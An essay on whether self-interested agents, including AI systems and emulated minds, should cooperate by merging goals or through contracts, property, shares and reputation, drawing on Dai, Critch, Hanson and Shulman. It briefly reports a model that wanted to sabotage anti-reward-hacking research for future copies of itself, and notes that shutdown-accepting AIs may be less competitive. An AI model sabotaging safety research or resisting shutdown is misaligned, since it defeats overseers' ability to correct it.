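# Contracts and shared ownership as alternatives to merging goals among self-interested agents

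## What choices do selfish agents have when they want to cooperate?

Agents that care only about their own fate can often do better by working together than against each other. They can do this in two broad ways. They can merge into a single new agent that takes over everything they owned and pursues a combination of what they wanted. Or they can stay separate and rely on the arrangements people already use with business partners and strangers, such as contracts, property, shares in a company and the expectation of meeting again. Economists have written a great deal about contracts and ownership. Merging mostly comes up in writing about artificial intelligence, because software minds, unlike human ones, can perhaps be combined.

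### Utility functions and selfish goals

An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company, a state, or an AI system. A utility function describes the goal by giving a number to every way the world could turn out, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For each action, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability given that action and adds up the results. This total is the action's expected utility, and the agent picks the action with the highest one. A standard example is an AI whose utility is the number of paperclips in existence, regardless of who makes or owns them.

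Two copies of the paperclip AI would have nothing to fight about, but selfish agents can conflict even when they are identical. A self-regarding goal, such as "resources for me", refers to the agent who has it. Philosophers also call such goals indexical, because "me", like "here" and "now", refers to something different depending on who uses it. If two robots run exactly the same program, which tells each to get as many resources as possible for itself, they will still fight over the same barrel of oil because each prefers the outcome in which it gets the oil.

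It is unclear whether training gives AI systems goals of this kind. In a comment on an online forum, Alex Meinke found it fairly plausible that training several agents against each other pushes towards them. But an AI that hands parts of a task to copies of itself has a reason to identify with those copies, and Meinke expected current training to involve substantially more of this delegation than of competition between agents. He also cited, as mild evidence, a model that had learned to value reward and wanted to sabotage research against reward hacking (getting reward without doing the intended task) to make things easier for future instances of itself.

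### What merging means

To merge, agents A and B build a new agent with the utility function

U = w·U_A + (1 − w)·U_B

and hand it all their information and assets. The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and fixes how much A's wishes count against B's.

The reason for using a weighted sum rather than another formula comes from a result in Critch (2017), *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, which considers two players who jointly build a machine to act for them. A policy for the machine is Pareto optimal if no other policy would leave both players better off. Critch proved that a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximises a weighted sum of the two players' expected utilities, for some pair of non-negative weights that add up to 1.

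The proof is geometric. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are A's and B's expected utilities. The machine can also choose at random between two policies at the start, so every point on the line segment between two available points is available too, which makes the region of available points convex. Through any point on the outer edge of a convex region, one can draw a straight line that has the whole region on one side, and the slope of that line gives the weights. Two parties who choose a policy that can't be improved for one without hurting the other have therefore implicitly chosen a w. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, an older result from welfare economics, leads to the same form, although the conditions under which a group has a single utility function are strict.

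The weights in a sum of two agents' utility functions mean little until both agents agree on units. If A multiplies its utility function by ten, its own choices don't change, but the sum counts its preferences ten times as much. The agents could rescale both functions to a common range before adding them. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) argues against this and for picking the compromise outcome directly. It favours the Nash bargaining solution, the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without a deal. Rescaling either utility function does not change that outcome.

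### Dai's argument for merging

The cryptographer Wei Dai made an early case for mergers between AIs in *trade or merge?* (2008), a short message to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. The message begins with two companies that want to cooperate. They can trade or merge, and both options have overheads.

Trade involves bargaining, which takes time and effort, and someone has to enforce the contracts. Companies that trade also miss opportunities when one knows something the other does not. For example, a seller that cannot prove its machine works may lose a sale that would have helped both companies. A merger avoids some of these problems but increases agency costs, which are the losses that arise when someone who acts for another has different aims, including the cost of monitoring. The merged company's staff still have their own aims, so a division head may pad the budget, and the owners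 pay for the padding or for auditors every year.

Two AIs that trade would face the same trading costs as the companies. If they merge instead, the successor has no separate aims to monitor, because they built it to want the weighted sum of their goals. They only have to check it once, during construction. Dai thought this much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running. If so, he wrote, any society of AIs may merge voluntarily into a singleton, a single agent with no rivals.

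Dai also considered minds that cannot merge but can change themselves. A group of them could agree to adopt the same combined utility function, which should work as well as merging if someone, such as a trusted third party, can verify and enforce the agreement. The process may stop when only two groups remain, since no third party is left to verify and enforce an agreement between them.

Dai (2019) makes a related argument about the size of firms in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. With human employees, coordination costs rise faster than headcount and eventually stop a company from growing, but Dai argues that general AI would lower those costs. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), the published version of a talk from December 2025, applies the same argument to empires. A pharaoh who wants to conquer new land has to send a general, who may decide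 he wants to be pharaoh himself. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it.

The arrangement depends mostly on the one-time check, and Dai's message gives no method for doing it. If the parents get the check wrong, they have given everything they own to an agent with different aims and cannot dismiss it. According to the talk, some trouble is also likely to remain inside very large merged minds, where parts may start reproducing for their own benefit, as cancer cells do in a body.

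Agents should sometimes refuse to merge their goals. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes an AI that wants paperclips and another that wants staples. Each gets 1 unit of utility if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. They cannot both succeed, but they can both fail, through a destructive war or by taking half each. If they build a successor that maximises the sum of their utilities, it will pursue whichever goal has the better odds, even slightly better, and drop the other. The AI with the worse odds can foresee this and will not agree. It would accept something close to a coin flip between the goals, but an agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a coin flip to the better of the two options. The AIs could flip the coin before they build the successor and let the result set the weight each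 goal gets, but the loser would then have good reason to back out.

In Dai's other example, two AIs with different beliefs find a locked safe. Each try at the combination costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 utils and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure of its own guess, but the guesses differ. If they stay separate, each AI tries its guess because it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 utils, which is more than 2. A merged AI that averages their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance and expect only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 utils from a try. It would leave the safe alone, so the two AIs would rather not merge.

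Critch's paper proposes that the machine handle such disagreements by judging each parent's prospects by that parent's own beliefs and, over time, giving more weight to the parent whose beliefs better predicted what the machine observed. In effect, the parents bet some of their influence on being right. Because the weights can change, the simple formula for U, a sum with fixed weights, applies only to parents who agree about the facts.

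If Dai is right, merging would affect more than the agents who merge. The economist Robin Hanson had hoped that robots would keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects human property. Dai replies in a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use law among themselves. Dai adds that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change it apparently could not merge with one that does not, and might be less competitive as a result.

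### The value handshake

Somebody still has to choose w, and one proposal, the value handshake, has two agents merge their goals with weights that follow their relative strength. LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, illustrates the idea with a passage by the blogger Scott Alexander. Humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in Andromeda build one that wants thumbtacks, and the two AIs meet. War would be bad for both, because the loser faces destruction, and even the winner has spent resources on weapons and may be weak enough afterward for a third party to attack. A losing side might also do something terrible out of spite. And if both can predict how the war would end, they don't need to fight it.

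Suppose they agree that the paperclip AI would win with probability 60%. Alexander has them both rewrite themselves into a common successor that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. He thinks this better than a treaty that divides the universe, since the successor can use each resource for whatever it suits best without any trading, and outsiders face a united front. (Alexander published the post on April Fools' Day. A wiki page about it, Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, reads the date as a way of keeping plausible deniability.)

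Weighting two AIs' utilities 0.6 and 0.4 does not necessarily split resources 60-40. Suppose each AI's utility is the number of items it likes, and a ton of metal makes equally many paperclips or thumbtacks. A successor that maximises 0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks will then make only paperclips, because each ton adds more to the weighted sum that way. It will make thumbtacks only from materials that yield more than one and a half times as many thumbtacks as paperclips. It will split resources 60-40 if both utilities have diminishing returns of the right shape. For example, if x is the share of matter that goes to paperclips and the utilities are ln x and ln(1 − x), the sum 0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln(1 − x) is largest at x = 0.6. The thumbtack AI should know which case applies before it agrees.

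### Why selfish goals make merging awkward

The AIs in these stories want certain objects to exist, so a successor that produces those objects satisfies them whether or not the parents still exist. Suppose instead that A wants resources for A. After the merger, the successor owns everything and A no longer acts. If A no longer exists, the successor has nobody to hold A's share for, and A has no reason to agree to the merger at any weight w. The successor might interpret "me" as itself, but neither parent wanted to enrich the successor. The parents could arrange for the successor to keep A running and support it, which would give the goal somebody to refer to, but A would then depend entirely on an agent it cannot control. The goal "resources for me" does not specify who should benefit after the merger, and someone has to decide that before anyone can compute the weighted sum.

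### A game with two agents

A small game shows what agents can gain by merging their goals. Agents A and B each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs are amounts of something each wants for itself.

| A's choice | B's choice | A gets | B gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| defect | cooperate | 5 | 0 | 5 |
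| cooperate | defect | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| defect | defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose two selfish agents, A and B, face a prisoner's dilemma. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so as separate agents they both defect and get 1 each. Promising to cooperate doesn't change this, because each still gains by breaking the promise.

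A merged agent makes both choices. Suppose its parents have solved the beneficiary problem, so it still counts what goes to A and to B. If it weights them equally, it picks mutual cooperation, which gives a total of 6 instead of 2.

This can fail when the weights are unequal. Mutual cooperation is worth 3 to the merged agent at any w, while the outcome in which only A defects is worth 5w. If w is above 0.6, the merged agent prefers to give A 5 and B nothing. B would get 1 by staying separate, so B refuses to merge. By the same reasoning, A refuses if w is below 0.4. A 70-30 merger would therefore fail here if the agents can't transfer payoffs between them, even though both could gain from a merger on more equal terms. The Nash bargaining solution is mutual cooperation, because each agent gains 2 over its fallback of 1, and any lottery that favours one of them gives a smaller product of their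 gains.

### Four substitutes for merging

Separate agents in this game lose 4 of the 6 available points. They have four main ways to recover some of those points while keeping their own goals.

- **Contracts.** An enforceable contract is an agreement whose breach a third party or a mechanism can detect and penalise. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), which develops contracts for agents built on language models, treats bare promises between AI agents as "cheap talk".
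- **Ownership of assets.** The owner of a machine or a data centre decides how to use it wherever no contract says otherwise, so the parties do not have to foresee every situation.
- **Shares.** An equity share is a claim to a fixed fraction of what an enterprise earns after its other obligations. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* likens the weights in a merged utility function to equity, but a shareholder keeps its own goal and is still there to collect. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety, Assadi proposes that AIs should have the right to earn wages, make contracts and hold property, stocks included.
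- **Repeated dealing.** If A and B expect to play again and remember what happened, a defection today can cost more in later rounds than it brings in now. This needs agents that last and that others can recognise, and an operator who can start and delete AI agents at will may leave them without a stable reputation to lose.

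## How would an economy of copied minds cooperate without shared values?

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes an economy of brain emulations, or "ems". Engineers make an em by scanning a particular human brain and running a computer model with the same connections, which then thinks and behaves much as that person did. Ems are unusual business partners because someone can copy or delete them in seconds, but in Hanson's account they cooperate through contracts, ownership and reputation without merging their goals.

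### The em scenario

Hanson makes a few assumptions about ems, then uses standard economics and other sciences to work out what follows from them. Copying an em is cheap and easy when there is spare hardware. The copy starts with exactly the same memories and habits as the original, and then their experiences diverge. Ems can run faster or slower than humans, at a cost roughly proportional to their speed, and can afford to save a backup at least every five minutes of their own time. Brains remain too complicated for anyone to understand well, so engineers can make some useful tweaks to an em but cannot redesign it. Markets are competitive, and governments regulate them little.

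Cheap copying and competition push wages down. Suppose an em (an emulated human mind) runs on hardware that costs $1 an hour and does work that sells for $10. Each extra copy earns a profit of $9 an hour, so owners keep making copies. This lowers the price of the work and raises the price of hardware until the gap nearly closes. Hanson estimates that once 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. The number of competitors matters because the owner of the only good em could limit the number of copies to keep its wage high.

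In Hanson's main scenario, nobody can redesign an em, so two ems can't build a successor whose goals are a weighted sum of their own. They have to bargain with each other, as people do. Hanson mentions mind merging only as a variation.

### Clans, firms and teams

Hanson calls all the copies of one original human a clan. He expects the 1,000 most productive clans to earn most of the wages, and everyone to know each by a single name, such as "John". Copies trust their clan more than people trust their families or identical twins, so the clan raises money, negotiates pay, buys consumer goods, takes part in politics and answers for what its members do.

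The last of these is useful to outsiders. An em on subsistence wages has few savings to pay damages with, and a copy that will end tonight has nothing to fear from a trial next month, but its clan has savings and will still exist. Suppose a John steals $100 from an employer, and the news lowers the wages of a million other Johns by one cent each. The clan loses $10,000, but the thief bears almost none of the loss, so the clan has to watch its own members. It can probably do so more cheaply than a stranger could, since it knows how Johns think.

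Human kin groups have also had to answer for their members. Bayesian Investor Blog (2014) credits a book on clan societies with a coherent theory of why this is necessary where courts and police are ineffective, at the expense of some individual rights. Hanson expects law to get easier for ems, partly because archived copies can show what an em knew and intended. The poverty and short lives of individual ems therefore explain clan liability among ems better than weak courts do.

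Clans also try to stay united by avoiding arguments and competition between members. Hanson thinks members will bond better if they don't meet each other directly.

A firm that employs several clans runs the risk that its staff will work for their relatives instead of the firm. But clans have reputations to protect, and they buy shares in the firms that employ them. A clan that owns 10% of a firm loses $10 for every $100 that its members' slacking costs the firm. Hanson expects the resulting trust to let firms keep employees on site and use distinctive styles of work, and to let employees put more effort into being useful and less into gaming their evaluations.

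In markets for mass labour, employers hire whole teams. A team's members are created together, mostly socialise with each other, almost never separate, and end or retire together. If the whole team is a copy of an earlier one, its members already know how the others work. Copied minds with rarer skills coordinate less about when to start and stop.

An em, unlike a human, can agree to the terms of its own life before that life begins. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson imagines ems settling these terms before making a copy. The copy starts with certain resources, and its life ends when it can no longer pay to live. The original has a reason to choose terms it could tolerate, because the copy will remember choosing them.

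The shortest-lived ems are spurs, copies that an em makes at the start of a workday and that end or retire by its close. Spurs do most of the work in the em economy, often on hour-long tasks. They cut costs by a factor of two or three, but they miss the chance to learn from the task. Hanson thinks an em will see the end of a spur as something it chooses not to remember, not as a death.

Spurs could also help when a seller cannot prove that its machine works, a problem that Dai counted against trade. The seller and the buyer each put a spur into what Hanson calls a safe, which lets out only one bit of information. Inside, the seller's spur can reveal everything it knows. The buyer's spur decides whether the deal is good, the safe reports yes or no, and both spurs end. The buyer learns whether it would agree if it knew the seller's secrets, but the secrets never leave the safe. Separate agents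 could then make some of the deals that Dai thought would require a merger.

Clans are also the main threat to these arrangements. An em in charge of hiring has a reason to hire members of its own clan and overlook their mistakes. Hanson thinks clan nepotism would be a bigger problem for ems than family nepotism is for people, and that ems would need strong policies to suppress it. For example, ems would rely less on professional experts, because an expert might vouch for a fellow clan member.

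In firms and cities, shifting coalitions of clans may dominate politics, since an outsider can often break up a majority by making one of its members a better offer. Lobbying and constant policy changes would then be expensive. Hanson expects ems to try many ways to limit this. Some of the institutions he favours leave less to lobby for. In a combinatorial auction, for instance, participants bid on packages of goods, such as land together with cooling and power, and the bids determine who gets what.

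### Shulman's superorganisms

Carl Shulman expects the same technology to lead to much closer cooperation. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), he argues that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related ems each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. The members remain separate minds but share one goal, much like Dai's AIs that all adopt the same combined utility function.

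Shulman's method for getting loyal members begins with a saved state of one em. The group runs copies of that state through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and inspects the software directly. If the saved state proves loyal, every copy starts out loyal. Copies might still drift apart as they have different experiences, so the group ends each one after a short period of work and replaces it with a fresh copy of the same saved state.

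For this to work, the copies have to accept their deletion. Shulman notes that many people who have thought about personal identity agree with the philosopher Derek Parfit that psychological continuity is what matters, whichever body or machine carries it. He cites a 2009 survey of philosophers that included a question about a teletransporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer toward the view that the traveller dies. As Shulman acknowledges, the question was about people's future selves, not copies living alongside them. Other copies might see deletion as death and accept it anyway, as a soldier accepts death for a country.

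Even a selfish em could have a reason to create unselfish copies. If A makes two copies, B and C, and cares equally about both, A will want them to care about each other. In the prisoner's dilemma of the previous section, copies that valued each other's points as much as their own would both cooperate.

Shulman thinks this loyalty would be economically valuable. People's productivity varies a lot with tiredness, distraction and boredom. A superorganism could save a worker at its most productive moment, run a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. He estimates that this might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks under about an hour. The superorganism could also put thousands or millions of copies through different kinds of training, use the best as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest.

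Someone has to pay for those experiments. If an improved em copies itself as much as it can, its wage soon falls to subsistence and whoever funded the research earns little. Patents and copyright might help, but labour would be such a large share of costs that businesses would be more tempted to pirate a good worker than they are to pirate any software today. A superorganism's members would limit their copying because they want the group to profit.

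When wages are near subsistence, a group with a small advantage can take over a market. Suppose hardware rents for $1.00 an hour and an ordinary em earns just that. A superorganism whose members earn $1.10 can offer $1.05 for the hardware, and the ordinary em can no longer afford to exist. But if loyalty makes members even slightly less productive overall, the superorganism is the one outbid. Shulman's argument therefore holds only if shared goals bring gains that selfish ems couldn't get by contract, and those gains exceed the costs of sharing goals.

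His most alarming example is a war between a power made up of superorganisms and one made up of self-concerned individuals. Whichever side strikes first destroys the other completely, but retaliation kills 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Each self-concerned individual would face a 90% chance of death, so one who maximizes expected value would agree to strike only if victory made a survivor's life more than ten times as valuable as the individual's present life. A superorganism would regard the loss as ordinary deletion and rebuild its population with the spoils. At Hanson's growth rates, where the economy doubles every few weeks, growing back from 10% would take a little over three doublings, or perhaps two or three months, provided the retaliation left enough factories standing.

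### Hanson's replies

Hanson disputes how much shared values help agents coordinate. Even agents with the same values can coordinate badly. For example, two rescuers who care equally about everyone in a burning street may still run to the same house. He also points out that companies and teams often instil strong loyalty, while nations instil much less and the world less still. If ems share values more easily than people do, he expects somewhat larger groups of like-minded agents, but far smaller than a single group that runs a civilisation. He grants that some groups would get the benefit of shared values without extra effort. Where one training course suits a range of jobs, all the workers in those jobs may be copies of the same trained em, which will help them coordinate a bit better.

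Hanson thinks most of the gains Shulman describes can be had easily through property, contract and trade, which humans have used for a long time. Farmers didn't need to be given shared values before they would work hard. They worked because they would starve if their land didn't yield enough food, and more efficient farmers often displaced them. Ems can likewise work under deals that set the terms of their lives. Hanson agrees that competition would favour minds that accept such deals peacefully, but he thinks this would take much less selection than producing devoted members of a superorganism.

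This is convincing for short tasks. Hanson's spurs do nearly the same job as Shulman's peak-state copies, at a similar saving. But a spur that changes its mind in its last hour has little left to lose. Whoever controls the hardware can still end it on time, but it could sabotage the work first. Hanson's ems guard against this with something like Shulman's staged tests. They agree to occasionally enter simulations that they cannot tell from reality, so an em in an unusual situation suspects a test and behaves well. A training experiment that runs for months requires more of a copy than a day as a spur, because a failed trainee has far more to lose than an afternoon's memories.

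Contracts look weakest against piracy. Hanson says ems fear mind-theft, and he lists surveillance and physical ID tags among the ways to protect property. But he also thinks a worldwide limit on copying would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. A company trying to limit copies of its best worker faces the same problem on a smaller scale. A superorganism doesn't have to police its own members, though it still has to guard against outside thieves.

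Contracts also can't pay a dead em for dying, so they don't reproduce the superorganism's willingness to strike first. Hanson answers the war example only with the general point that a group may not need shared values to coordinate its actions. But the example may depend less on shared values than on how ems think about death. A selfish em has much less to fear from a 90% loss if it has a safe backup abroad and counts being restored from it as surviving. Hanson expects that ems need not fear death in war, only the destruction.

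Copies who love each other might not steal from each other, but copies of someone else would still steal from them or even enslave them. Ems therefore need property rights anyway, and Hanson argues that once those rights exist, applying them within a clan takes little effort compared with keeping everyone's values the same.

Shulman's plan for peace between superorganisms supports this. Two states that distrust each other, each run by a superorganism, could sign a treaty and enforce it with joint inspection teams made up of copies from both sides. The teams would run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, and each member could raise the alarm independently. Their messages would be short and public so that they couldn't carry hidden codes. Regular resets to a saved state would keep an inspector from using what it saw to plan an attack. Dai had worried that the last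 two groups of AIs would have no third party to enforce a merger, and a joint team might serve as one. But in Shulman's plan the two sides still have different goals and rely on the treaty to keep the peace.

The need for property rights would shrink if one clan came to own nearly everything. In the book's chapter *Variations*, Hanson expects the top few clans to slowly gain a larger share of jobs and capital through new tweaks, luck, and better knowledge of which clan suits which job. Since he suggests the em era might last only a year or two, this concentration may not go very far.

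If one central em allows only short-lived copies of itself, the copies can't specialise in different jobs. Suppose a copy trained in law scores 10 at law and 4 at engineering, a copy trained in engineering scores the reverse, and a copy trained in both scores 7 at each. A group that uses only the third copy does each job 30% worse than a group with both specialists. Hanson thinks there may be no easy way to combine the two specialists into one mind.

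A superorganism could avoid part of this loss by keeping two saved states, a lawyer and an engineer, and testing both for loyalty. The amount of testing would then grow with the number of specialities rather than the number of workers. The superorganism would still lose what each copy learns on the job, but Hanson's spurs also lose what they learn, and they do most of the work in his economy. The objection is strongest for long careers in changing conditions, where values may shift along with skills. Hanson doubts that anyone can store a large mind's values in a small separate file that stays fixed while the rest of the mind adapts.

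He also argues that evolution has long selected for humans who are loyal to their teams, so increasing loyalty further would weaken some other trait, such as mental agility. This seems less persuasive, because human evolution almost never involved groups of copies, and natural selection has produced extreme self-sacrifice where relatives are genetically very close, as among the cells of a body.

In another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson compares em clans with the strong family clans of farming societies, whose members intermarried and lived and worked together for generations. Industrial economies suppressed family clans because factories and cities needed people who would move, change jobs and deal fairly with strangers, all of which clans discouraged. Hanson thinks societies gained far more from this flexibility than they lost in cooperation. He expects em firms and cities to make the same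 choice by watching for nepotism and not relying too heavily on any one clan.

Research on family firms gives this some support. ECGI's *Family Firms and the Employee Talent Gap* describes a study in which the average IQ of employees improved when an outsider replaced a family member as chief executive, relative to firms that kept the role in the family. In a randomised survey, high-achieving students at the University of Copenhagen were less interested in applying to family-controlled firms even when wages and other job attributes were the same.

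Kinship also has advantages. The economist Thomas Noe finds that when an owner's main problem is giving a manager good incentives, closer kinship always makes a family-run firm more efficient, although it may encourage nepotistic hiring. When the main problem is getting the manager to accept the job, closer kinship makes the firm less efficient. An em clan would have some of the same trouble as a family firm, but unlike a family, it could make many copies of its best member and train each for a different job.

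A commenter on Overcoming Bias agreed that giant em clans would have big costs but saw no reason why other aids to cooperation, such as better reputation systems, should make an economy less flexible. This seems right, because clans tie people to particular partners, while a reputation that anyone can look up makes it easier to work with strangers. The history of clans is therefore limited evidence about other aids to cooperation.

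### Which claims need human minds?

Econlib (2016) complained that Hanson tacitly treats ems as just as human as his readers. It argued that a truly agnostic author would have spent roughly half the book on the lives of biological humans, whereas Hanson spent about 2%. Which contracts ems would sign, and whether they would steal, depends heavily on whether they behave like humans and little on whether they count morally. Some of Hanson's institutions rely on humanlike behavior more than others.

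Low wages, for instance, require only cheap copying and competition. The safe works for any software agent that can copy itself and trusts its copy's judgment. The idea of a clan reputation and the case for making the whole group liable both apply to any program whose copies behave alike.

Hanson extrapolates the trust within a clan from how people feel about their families and twins, but copies of an AI might not feel that way about each other. Designers might also build an AI that accepts deletion without any view about survival, which would make Shulman's evidence from philosophers irrelevant. Hanson's claim that extra loyalty reduces mental agility relies on the history of the human brain, so it may not hold for minds with a different history.

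The assumption that nobody can redesign minds matters most here, because it rules out merging. Hanson expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human-level ability when ems arrived, leaving a long period of high demand for em labour. Other kinds of AI have arrived before ems, and nobody has yet emulated a human brain. If engineers can reshape these AIs much more freely than a scanned brain, the AIs could use Dai's alternative and merge.

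### Would AIs that can merge need law?

*Prefer Law To Values*, also on Overcoming Bias, extends Hanson's case for institutions to robots in general. He asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. Most would look for people they know, low prices, demand for their skills, and safety from theft and violence, and few would study surveys of the inhabitants' values. Hanson thinks people should choose robots in the same way. He argues that robots' values matter a little, for example if robots can vote or crowd the hiking trails humans use, but that humans should mostly want capable robots under a shared law that both sides accept.

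Once robots are vastly more capable than people, humans will have few skills to sell and will live more like retirees, on what they own. Hanson therefore wants robots to live under the same law as humans. Robots who rely on property rights every day would presumably be reluctant to weaken those rights by robbing humans.

In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai replies that AIs able to merge have no use for law among themselves. If so, the need for such law gives them no reason to respect human property. Dai concludes that efforts to carry today's legal institutions into the AI era would probably be futile, to the extent that AIs are likely to be able to merge.

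The conclusion holds only if nearly all the powerful AIs merge. If they form several groups, each group may do without law internally, but the groups still need to stop theft and violence between them, as Hanson's clans do. AIs with self-regarding goals also have less reason to merge.

It's also uncertain how easily AIs could merge. One participant in the 2023 discussion *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* doubted that cooperating is trivial even with a near-copy of oneself. The same participant expected most AIs to end up working for some group of humans, probably their creators or closest colleagues. Another objection was that AIs may have no explicit utility functions to combine. Dai answered that self-improving AIs might well acquire them, because an explicit goal is harder to manipulate. He added that AIs without them could still negotiate and build a successor with compromise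 values.

*Prefer Law To Values* has a weakness even if AIs never merge. A group can respect property among its members and ignore everyone else's. European powers signed treaties dividing Africa among themselves, and these did nothing to protect the people who lived there. Humans would need the AIs' law to cover them, and some AIs to have a reason to enforce it on humans' behalf.

Agents can also rely on shared goals within a group and on contracts and courts between groups. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes AI-controlled companies, called A-corps, that own the computing power and other resources AIs need. An AI that controls such a company has a strong incentive to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because others might use the resources for something else. Over time, each company should become a coherent agent that responds to legal incentives such as liability. It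 would then resemble a Hansonian clan, except that shared goals would hold its members together and they would not need to be copies of the same human.

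## How much of a shared goal can an enforceable contract reproduce?

Suppose that agents A and B, who each end up with 1 point because both defect, can use a court that sees every move and never makes a mistake. Before they play, they sign a contract under which an agent who defects pays the other 2.5 points. If both defect, the fines cancel out. The payoffs are now as follows.

| A's choice | B's choice | A gets | B gets | Total |
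|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperate | cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| defect | cooperate | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| cooperate | defect | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| defect | defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 2.5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 2.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both cooperate and neither pays the fine. Their total is 6, the same outcome a merged agent with equal weights would choose, although each still cares only about its own points.

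Any fine above 2 has this effect, because an agent gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator. The agents can also divide the gain from cooperation through payments. A 70-30 merger failed in this game because the merged agent would have given A everything. Under a contract, B can pay A 1 point for signing, which leaves A with 4 and B with 2, and both still have a reason to cooperate.

Real courts miss some defections, and a defector may have little for the court to collect. Suppose the court detects a defection with probability q and can collect at most 4 points. An agent that defects against a cooperator then expects 5 − 4q, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating only if q is above one half. With a fine of 2.5, q would have to be above 0.8. If the court also fines innocent agents with probability f, q − f must exceed one half when the fine is 4.

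A weaker court still helps some. At q = 0.4, if the other agent cooperates, an agent still does better by defecting, with an expected payoff of 3.4. If the other defects, it expects 1.6 from cooperating, because the defector may have to pay it, compared with 1 from defecting. It is therefore stable for one agent to defect while the other cooperates, which gives them a total of 5 instead of the 2 they would get if both defected.

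### The Coase theorem

Economists call the general version of this idea the Coase theorem, after Ronald Coase, who set out the reasoning in 1960. It concerns externalities, which are harms or benefits to one party from another's actions. If the parties can bargain at little expense over clearly defined rights, they will reach an outcome that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off, whoever holds the rights at the start.

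For example, suppose A's machine earns A $5 a day but costs B $8 a day by disturbing B's work. If B has a right to quiet, A would have to pay B at least $8 a day to run the machine, so A turns it off. If A has a right to run it, B can pay A between $5 and $8 a day to turn it off. The machine stops in both cases, and the right only determines whether B has to pay A.

But if bargaining costs $4 a day, it costs more than the $3 the parties would gain by stopping the machine. They make no deal, and the machine runs whenever A holds the right. Coase emphasised that real bargaining is costly, which is why it matters whom the law favours at the start. According to *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, some economists speculate that AI agents could lower these costs dramatically, in a "Coasean Singularity". The parties would still need to know roughly what a deal is worth and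 be able to rely on payment.

### Contracts between learning agents

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) tested contracts between agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. One agent proposes a contract that specifies how much reward passes between the agents for each situation and combination of actions. Any agent can veto it. If all accept, each can still act as it likes, but the reward is transferred automatically.

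Researchers have proved that if the agents have a rich enough set of contracts to choose from, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game maximises total reward. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its own plan at any point in the game, so no agent relies on threats it would not carry out.

The game between A and B shows how the proof works. Suppose A proposes the contract. B gets 1 without a contract, so it rejects anything worse, and A can get at most 5 of the 6 points. A can reach 5 with a contract that has a large enough fine and transfers 2 points from B to A on signing. B then gets 3 − 2 = 1 and is indifferent between accepting and refusing. If B refused, A could offer B a hundredth of a point more, and B would accept.

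For longer games, the proof uses a fine equal to the most an agent could earn from then on. If an agent can earn at most R per step and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by δ, the fine is R/(1 − δ). With R = 1 and δ = 0.99, the fine is 100.

The proposer thus takes the whole gain from cooperating. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the transfers when fairness matters, though this may reduce the total gain.

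The proof also seems to treat each agent's vote as decisive. If the agents vote simultaneously and each expects the others to reject the contract, no single agent can change the result by accepting, so universal rejection is also stable.

The theorem assumes that the contract can depend on everything that happens, that it can impose any fine needed, and that payment is certain. If the largest fine A and B could write into a contract were 1.5, defecting against a cooperator would still yield 3.5, and the contract would fail even with a perfect court. The first assumption can be relaxed a little. If the next state of the world always reveals who deviated from the plan, the contract can depend on states alone rather than on actions.

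The experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents in five environments. Two were simple games, a prisoner's dilemma and a game in which agents decide how much to invest in a common fund. The other three unfold over many steps:

- In Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if a nearby river is clean. Cleaning earns nothing. The contract pays an agent for each piece of waste it removes.
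- In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples close by. The contract fines an agent for eating an apple where few are left.
- In Emergency Merge, an ambulance behind a line of cars loses 100 points per step until it gets through, while each car loses 1. The ambulance can pay the cars to let it pass.

Payments matter in the last case because the cars would never agree to wait for free. Without payments, an agreement can only commit agents to certain actions, so every agent must gain from those actions to accept it.

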